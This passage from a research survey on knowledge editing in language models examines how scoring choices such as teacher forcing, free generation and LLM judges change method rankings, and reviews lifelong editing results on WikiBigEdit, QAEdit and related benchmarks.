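| | Own words, free, GPT-4o-mini | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 30.1% |
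| With instruction | Teacher forcing, cut, token match | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| | Own words, cut, token match | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| | Own words, cut, GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| | Own words, free, GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but they count the leaked length of the answer as part of it. The table gives enough detail to separate the effect of the leaked length from that of the leaked words. With the bare question, having the model continue from its own words lowers the five methods' scores by an average of 4 points, and having it generate its own stopping point lowers them by 61. With the instruction, the drops are 19 and 20 points. The leaked length therefore matters at least as much as the leaked words, and far more with the bare question.

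The effect of each part of the evaluation depends on the others. The instruction lowers every score when the scorer truncates the answer. But when the model must stop by itself, the instruction raises FT-M's score from 20.2% to 52.8%, presumably because the question-and-answer format prompts the model to finish after a short reply. The choice of judge matters least: replacing the token match with GPT-4o-mini lowers the score by 3 points with the bare question and by 7 with the instruction.

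Some of the loss from free stopping comes from untidy answers rather than forgotten facts. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. A reader would still learn the right name, but the instructions to GPT-4o-mini list a repeated correct answer as an example of an incorrect one. Other continuations add false statements, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The WILD score counts both kinds of failure, so it measures whether the whole reply is acceptable, a stricter test than whether the edit changed the fact.

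Later papers have adopted only some of these changes. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses ordinary generation as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues as the reason. *HoReN* (2026), which introduces a method for making large numbers of edits, also lets the model continue from its own words, but it fixes the answer's length to the target's and counts matching tokens. In the controlled tests with the bare question, that combination gave scores between 76.5% and 100%. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) list several recent papers that still use teacher forcing. They add that most targets in editing datasets are shorter than five tokens, and that even a good judge assesses only the text of an answer, which doesn't reveal whether the old belief is gone.

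### Why GRACE falls from first place to last

GRACE had the highest edit success in HalluEditBench. On QAEdit, it scores 1.2% under WILD with Llama-2 and 1.8% with each of the other two models. The controlled tests show that the instruction alone is enough to cause scores this low. When the scorer cuts the answer at the target's length, GRACE scores 99.2% with the bare question and 0.3% with the instruction.

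GRACE is this sensitive because it looks up corrections by the activation of the prompt's last token. The instruction adds words before the question and ends the prompt with "A:", so the last token is now a colon. If the colon's activation lies outside the radius, the model behaves as if unedited and gives its old answer, which is wrong because Yang and colleagues chose questions that the model fails.

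Yang and colleagues instead attribute the drop in both GRACE's and WISE's scores mainly to errors that follow a correct answer. This only partly explains GRACE's drop. With the bare question, free stopping lowers its score from 99.2% to 30.1%. With the instruction, however, GRACE almost never gives a correct answer to begin with, so later errors can't explain much of its low score.

The explanation fits WISE better. With the instruction, WISE scores 48.2% if the scorer cuts the answer and 10.8% if it does not. WISE also kept more of its success than GRACE did. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, WISE averaged 17% edit success, ranging from 2.4% for Mistral on QAEdit to 52.1% for Llama-2 on CounterFact. The paper's text puts both methods below 5%, but WISE was below 5% in only two of the nine combinations.

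However, repeating the exact wording of the edit cannot fully explain GRACE's first place in HalluEditBench. In the controlled tests, GRACE still trailed ROME and MEMIT by at least 16 points when the prompt was only the question and the model chose when to stop. HalluEditBench may have counted answers with extra text as correct, or its models may have stopped sooner. GRACE's settings may also have differed. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged in Yang and colleagues' single edits, but Huang and colleagues found that it changed more than 60% of the answers to their locality questions on two models. A larger radius could both raise success and lower locality. Huang and colleagues' locality questions also concern the subject of the edit, so their activations may lie closer to the stored one.

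GRACE's failures also suggest how an unedited model would score. With the instruction and teacher forcing, GRACE matched 41.2% of the target tokens, but GPT-4o-mini accepted only 0.3% of the answers the model generated on its own. Teacher forcing thus seems to give a score of about 40% on questions the model gets wrong.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly. They put 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE to unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used another language model to compare the replies with the recorded answers. The replies agreed with those answers on 33% of the questions. Teacher forcing scored 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Because it separates known from unknown facts by only three points, teacher forcing is a poor test of whether an edit has taught the model a fact.

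GRACE's score on reworded questions provides a second baseline. Under WILD, it scored 8% to 10% on QAEdit's paraphrases, higher than on the original questions. If its corrections rarely apply to paraphrases, this is roughly how often an unedited model answers a paraphrase correctly after failing the original. Every other method's generalization score probably also includes some paraphrases that the model would have answered correctly without editing.

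### Other rules and other winners

Other properties of a scoring rule besides strictness also affect the ranking. Pohl and colleagues compared three rules on the same edits. They used GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with 2,048 records from each dataset and batches of 16 edits. The first rule counts the target tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. The second checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. The third searches for the target in 20 generated tokens.

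They tested MEMIT, LoRA and two editors that put facts in the prompt. One of these includes all 16 edits, and the other retrieves the four most similar to the question. These are the results for GPT-J on CounterFact:

| Scoring rule | All edits in prompt | Retrieved edits | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target tokens ranked first | 39.1% | 36.5% | 31.2% | 35.6% | 9.5% |
| New answer against old | 79.4% | 80.0% | 86.6% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
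| Target in generated text | 51.1% | 50.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 20.0% |

MEMIT ranks first under the second rule, which is CounterFact's own, but last under the first rule and third under the final one. It shows the same pattern on GPT-2 XL. The scores evidently pool all of a record's prompts, including those that test locality, since an unedited model would not otherwise reach 61.4% on a comparison with false answers. MEMIT's lead may therefore come partly from disturbing neighbouring facts less, rather than from inserting the new answer more reliably.

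On another dataset, RippleEdits, whether editing helps depends on the scoring rule. RippleEdits tests the consequences of an edit and includes questions whose answers should stay the same. Unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% when Pohl and colleagues searched the generated text for the target, higher than after any kind of editing, but only 35.3% when they counted target tokens, lower than after every kind.

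Searching for the target string makes the opposite mistake to WILD, because it accepts an answer containing the target almost regardless of the surrounding text. In one case, the question was where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the target was "Rome". The model wrote about his career in parliament and then gave Rome as his birthplace, which counted as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that such false matches become more common beyond about 30 tokens. The target appeared late in most of the 200 answers, so the sample is weak evidence of how common false matches are overall.

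A capable enough language model can judge answers better than string search. On the answers checked by hand, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 88% to 92% for string search. The smaller Mistral-7B agreed only 63% to 76% of the time. These samples are small, but they suggest a paper should report how well its judge agrees with people.

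### Locality scores have the same problem

Locality measures have several of the same faults. CounterFact's measure tests whether the true answer to a neighbouring question is still more probable than the edit's new answer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues pointed out that this misses two kinds of damage. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre could make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" cannot detect.

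Their CounterFact+ test deals with the first problem by putting the edited statement before each neighbouring prompt. ROME scored lower on this test, and a different editor came first.

| GPT-J, share of neighbouring prompts answered as wanted | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% |

FT-L may keep neighbouring facts intact partly because its edits have less effect, as they carry over to paraphrases less well than those of the other two methods. For the second problem, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, over the whole vocabulary. By this measure, FT-L also did best on the harder prompts with GPT-J. With GPT-2 XL, MEMIT was narrowly ahead, although FT-L had the highest share of correct answers,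 so the result depends on both the prompts and the measure.

Liu and colleagues object to scoring against recorded answers at all. An edit should leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, but most locality scores compare the edited model with a dataset's answer, which the model may never have given. A model that replies "MIT" fails if the dataset's answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Under teacher forcing, a model that knows nothing about the question can still earn credit, because "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation once the scorer has supplied "Massachusetts".

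They propose comparing the model with its former self. Let S_k(q, θ) be the k tokens that the model ranks highest immediately after question q. The score is the share of these that survive the edit:

|S_k(q, θ) ∩ S_k(q, θ′)| / k.

If four of the five highest-ranked tokens are still among the top five afterwards, the score for k = 5 is 80%.

To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues used a setting in MEMIT that controls how strongly it protects other facts. MEMIT chooses the change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimises

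Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²,

where the kᵢ are keys for the edited facts, the mᵢ are the values that lead to the new answers, and the kⱼ are keys for other knowledge. A larger λ makes disturbing other keys more costly. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch at each of several values of λ. The "top token" columns use k = 1.

| λ | CounterFact, old answer against new | CounterFact, top token kept | ZsRE, teacher forcing | ZsRE, top token kept |
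|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

Weakening the protection ten-thousandfold changed the usual CounterFact score by less than three points. On ZsRE, the usual score was higher after editing than before, even when the model's first word had changed on 70% of the questions. An editing method can therefore show almost no loss of locality while changing the model's behaviour a good deal.

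However, the new measure probably overstates the loss of knowledge because it uses only the first token of the reply. A chat model might begin with "The" before editing and go straight to a name afterwards, without any change in its knowledge. Something similar may have happened on ZsRE, where the share of locality questions on which every token of the recorded answer ranked first rose from 0.2% to 5.2% at the usual λ. This rise suggests that 2,000 short answers had taught the model to reply in the same style. Whether a change of style counts as damage depends on what the model's owner wants to preserve.

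The two kinds of measure sometimes rank the ten editing methods differently. On ZsRE, PMET, a method related to MEMIT, scored 47.8% for locality under teacher forcing, while MEMIT scored 43.3%. But PMET kept the model's top token on only 13.1% of the questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranks the ten methods similarly on CounterFact and ZsRE. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.10 for the usual locality measures and 0.82 for those that compare the model before and after editing. The 0.10 is partly an artefact, because one of the two τ values it averages compares rankings from different measures, the old-against-new test on CounterFact and teacher forcing on ZsRE. The only usual measure they applied to both datasets requires every token of the recorded answer to rank first, and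 its τ was 0.28. Four of the ten methods also had nearly identical scores on CounterFact, so tiny differences could reorder them.

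## Half a million real changes of fact: WikiBigEdit

The QAEdit results so far come from single edits, but a company keeping a language model up to date would have to make thousands of edits to the same copy. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit to test this in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, using changes that people made to the database Wikidata. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs, over twenty times the number of records in CounterFact.

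### From database changes to questions

Thede and colleagues compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024, covering eight periods of ten days to a month each. From each comparison they kept the facts that were new or different in the later snapshot. They dropped facts with non-Roman characters or very long names, and any fact whose subject and relation had several objects. The smallest period has 26,790 pairs and the largest has 121,754.

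Only the database changes are natural, since language models wrote all the questions. GPT-3.5 turned each fact into a question. GPT-4o-mini then reworded the question, and also rewrote it in the voice of a character such as a pirate, detective or caveman, to test generalization. Each edit also comes with a question that tests locality by asking about a similar fact with a different answer.

Two-step questions join a pair of changed facts. For example, if the facts are that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, the question is who makes the product that podcasts are named after, without mentioning the iPod. About 3.9% of the changes could be joined like this. Some of the resulting questions are probably odd, because one of the sample questions given to the language model was "Who owns the instance of Intelligent Land Investments?", with the answer "Entrepreneur".

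Wikidata often changes because volunteers add old facts that were missing, not because the world has changed. The set therefore includes questions about who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, a medieval Persian scholar, and which continent Krasnodar is in. Many of these facts could have been in a model's training data. The five models that Thede and colleagues tested did noticeably worse on facts dated 2023 or 2024 than on earlier ones.

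The models had not solved 82% of the questions before any update, so the other 18%, about 90,000 questions, are not confirmed errors. The 82% is also hard to interpret, because the same models scored between 41% and 50% on the same questions before updating, and Thede and colleagues do not explain the difference. The accuracy score may give partial credit for matching tokens, or a question may count as unsolved if any one of the five models missed it.

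### Editing against fine-tuning and retrieval

Thede and colleagues compared editing methods with two more general ways of updating a model. One was fine-tuning with LoRA, for ten passes over each period's facts. In a variant, they merged the weights after each period:

w_merged = 0.75 · w_base + 0.25 · w_adapted,

where w_base is the weight before the period's training and w_adapted the weight after it. If training moves a weight from 1.00 to 1.40, merging sets it to 1.10, so no single period can change the model very much.

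The other was retrieval, which does not change the model's weights. It stores every question and answer along with a vector that represents the question's meaning. When a new question arrives, the system finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors and adds those questions and their answers to the prompt.

On Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT on the edited questions fell to nearly zero within about 250 edits. WISE matched retrieval for the first few hundred edits but fell back to its starting accuracy within 10,000. This happened on all three models on which Thede and colleagues ran WISE.

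The general methods lasted through all eight periods. These are average accuracies over the five models:

| Method | Edited question | Reworded | In character | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45% | 43% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| LoRA | 53% | 47% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| LoRA with merging | 63% | 58% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 84% | 73% | 49% | 54% |

Retrieval's 97% is expected, because the test repeats questions stored word for word. Its 84% on reworded questions is more impressive, though accuracy on those from older periods fell as the store filled with similar entries. Retrieval also made each answer take up to twice as long to compute.

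On two-step questions, retrieval was barely better than LoRA with merging. These questions leave out the entity that links the two facts, so retrieval found both facts only 10% of the time. Even when it found both, the models rarely combined them.

The locality scores rose after updating with merging or retrieval, even though locality is meant to measure what stays the same. The scores apparently count correct answers rather than unchanged ones. Thede and colleagues also drew some of the locality questions from the changed facts, so a model could have learned the answers from other updates.

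Plain LoRA did better than LoRA with merging for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then did worse. Its accuracy on Mistral-7b dropped from 49% to 29%, a failure that isn't visible in its average.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the editing methods. LoRA trained on tens of thousands of facts together, ten times each, while ROME and MEMIT had to insert them one by one. Thede and colleagues therefore also gave MEMIT the first 10,000 facts in a single batch. The model no longer collapsed, but its accuracy was still lower than before editing. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, MEMIT did well on the first batch and collapsed on later ones.

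### Real facts or too many edits?

Thede and colleagues edited models only with real facts, so their results don't show whether constructed facts would have done less damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues compare the two in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, using QAEdit, ZsRE and CounterFact in turn. For QAEdit, they chose questions that all three unedited models had answered wrongly. The table shows edit success under their stricter scoring alongside their results for single edits, averaged over the models. The "other methods" are ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE and WISE.

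| Methods | Edits | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other methods | 1 | 41% | 50% | 35% |
| | 1,000 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| FT-M | 1 | 57% | 84% | 58% |
| | 1,000 | 33% | 40% | 40% |

The average on QAEdit for all methods except FT-M is 2.8%. The paper gives it as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M.

Success rates fall about as much on constructed facts as on real questions, so the number of edits must be the main cause. The averages understate the change for some methods because GRACE already failed on almost all single edits under this scoring. ROME and MEMIT, which succeeded on 55% to 89% of single edits, never exceeded 13% after 1,000. MEND scored zero everywhere because its editor learns to change the original model, and that training no longer fits once the weights have changed.

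FT-M kept more of its edits but damaged the rest of the model. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, Llama-2 answered 7% of unrelated questions as wanted, Mistral 20%, and Llama-3 0.4%.

Yang, Sun and colleagues tracked the collapse in a smaller experiment, using MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3 in five batches of 20 and retesting all the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch started out well, but the model lost more of those edits with every later batch. Each new batch was also less successful than the one before.

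*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation based on the structure of the weight matrices. Any such matrix can be written as a sum,

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

in which each term turns an input along the direction vᵢ into an output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. In Llama-3-8B, the terms with the largest σᵢ are closely tied to the model's general abilities. One edit adds a small matrix that hardly affects them, but the changes from many edits accumulate and gradually corrupt these dominant directions. Nothing in this account depends on whether the inserted facts are true.

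WISE had much worse side effects when the edits came from real questions. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, it gave the wanted answer to at least 97% of unrelated questions on every model. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, it did so for only 0.3% to 18%, even though the unrelated questions came from the same source in both tests. WISE can probably detect which inputs concern an edit more easily when the edits all follow ZsRE's templates. But templates alone don't guarantee good locality, since the results on CounterFact, which also uses templates, ranged from 8% to 91%.

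### Perfect edit success in a broken model

A standard evaluation can miss the collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Edit success stayed at 1.00, and locality looked normal. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, three of the five model-method pairs fell to about that level: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and LoRA with aggressive settings on Mistral (21.3%). Qwen scored 62.8% before editing and 60.5% after MEMIT's edits.

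An edit success of 1.00 seems to contradict MEMIT's near-zero scores on CounterFact in the QAEdit study. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Anand's probes compare the probabilities of two candidate answers, which Anand describes as the usual way to define edit success. A model that can no longer write a sentence may still give "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". Anand also applied MEMIT's edits in batches of 100, which damages the model less than applying them one at a time.

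Anand used the methods' published settings except for the size of the text sample that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to estimate which directions to protect. Anand cut that sample from 100,000 to 20,000, which may have made the damage worse. But Yang, Tang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning study is discussed below, also found that AlphaEdit ruined Qwen and that MEMIT harmed Mistral much more than Qwen.

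Anand's main result concerns damage that MMLU doesn't detect either. Qwen received a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, and had to answer a question about a fact that no edit had touched. The unedited model was right 59% of the time. After 1,000 edits with a cautious version of LoRA, it was right 47% of the time, although its MMLU score had not changed. Real searches would rarely return three such documents together, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary use. But the result suggests that a company cannot count on retrieval to make up for the weaknesses of a heavily edited model.

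Recent work on long edit sequences has started to measure this kind of harm. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* lists general capabilities as a fourth criterion, alongside edit success, generalization and locality.

### Methods built for long sequences

AlphaEdit tries to prevent the accumulation of damage by restricting each change Δ to a weight matrix W. If the columns of K₀ are the keys for knowledge that should survive, AlphaEdit requires

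ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer then gives the same output as before for every protected key. In practice these keys come from a sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover knowledge outside it.

RLEdit addresses MEND's weakness. It uses reinforcement learning to train an editor on whole sequences of edits, so that the editor adapts to a model that keeps changing. UltraEdit, from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, needs no training. For each edit it records the activation entering a layer and the gradient that would make the new answer more likely. It then calculates one change for the whole batch,

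Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV,

where each row of H is an edit's activation and each row of V is the change in output that its gradient calls for. UltraEdit rescales these quantities by a running mean and standard deviation, which it updates as the model drifts. When Gu and colleagues froze those statistics, average edit success after 20,000 ZsRE edits fell from 84% to 1%.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how such methods handle real and constructed facts, in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They made 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. From WikiBigEdit they used only questions that all three models had got wrong. They scored free-running answers, as in the QAEdit study, but with every method they trained the model to end its answer with a stop marker, which prevents many of the overlong answers that failed in that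 study. The table shows edit success averaged over the three models; LocFT-BF is their own method.

| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RLEdit | 49% | 49% | 66% |
| UltraEdit | 38% | 56% | 60% |
| WISE | 9% | 22% | 34% |
| AlphaEdit | 24% | 44% | 24% |
| MEMIT | 30% | 59% | 18% |

RLEdit, UltraEdit and WISE all did better on WikiBigEdit than on either constructed set, so real facts are not harder in general. But the choice of data changes the ranking below first place. MEMIT drops from second on CounterFact to last on WikiBigEdit.

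AlphaEdit's success rate depended far more on the model than on the dataset. It was 65% on both ZsRE and WikiBigEdit with Llama-3, but 3% on both with Mistral. With Qwen, it was 3% on ZsRE and 5% on WikiBigEdit. Gu and colleagues found a similar split after 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits, with 63% on Llama-3 and zero on Mistral. Even Llama-3 answered only 0.01% of the two-step questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit, compared with 36% after editing with UltraEdit.

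The two studies have conflicting results for UltraEdit on Mistral. Gu and colleagues report 76% success after 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits, while Yang, Tang and colleagues found 34% after only 3,000. Those 3,000 edits also cut the model's average score on five general tests from 45% to 25%. The same number of ZsRE or CounterFact edits did almost no harm, so in this case the problem appeared only with real facts. The studies used different versions of Mistral and different scoring, so it is unclear how general the problem is.

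### Fine-tuning in a different order

LocFT-BF is ordinary fine-tuning of one small part of the network. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers trained on each fact until the model had learned it and then moved on, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Machine learning researchers normally go through the whole training set several times. Switching to this procedure, with nothing else changed, raised FT-M's edit success on 1,000 ZsRE edits from 75% to 99.7% on Llama-3 and from 41% to 100% on Mistral.

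The new order did not prevent damage to general abilities, and FT-M's score on the general tests even fell slightly on Mistral. Averaging the gradient over several facts at each step helped, as did changing a different part of the network. Yang, Tang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama-3 and found that nearly all of them could store the new facts, but editing single matrices in the later feed-forward layers did the least damage. On WikiBigEdit, the resulting method lowered Llama-3's general score from 57.3% to 56.9%, and the edited model answered 74% of reworded questions correctly. In a test on 1,000 QAEdit questions with another Qwen model, edit success was 96%, but the model answered only 41% of reworded questions correctly.

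These results come from a somewhat easier task, since the method gets all the facts at once. GRACE's designers assumed that errors arrive one at a time and need immediate correction. Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that an operator can store past edits and fine-tune again on the whole collection, either for each new edit or once enough have built up. They measured 0.27 seconds per edit for Llama-3 on ZsRE, so a collection of 100,000 would take about seven and a half hours, which seems acceptable for a weekly update but too slow for an urgent correction.

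The largest tests of this approach use constructed data. After 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, edit success was 99.8% and the general score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the general ability of two smaller models fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, reports good answers after 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, but those edits also came from ZsRE.

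UltraEdit has come closest to handling all of WikiBigEdit. After 500,000 edits, Gu and colleagues measured 66% success on GPT-J, 72% on Mistral and 69% on Llama-3. But they checked general abilities only in runs of up to 20,000 ZsRE edits, which is about where Yang, Tang and colleagues saw the decline begin.
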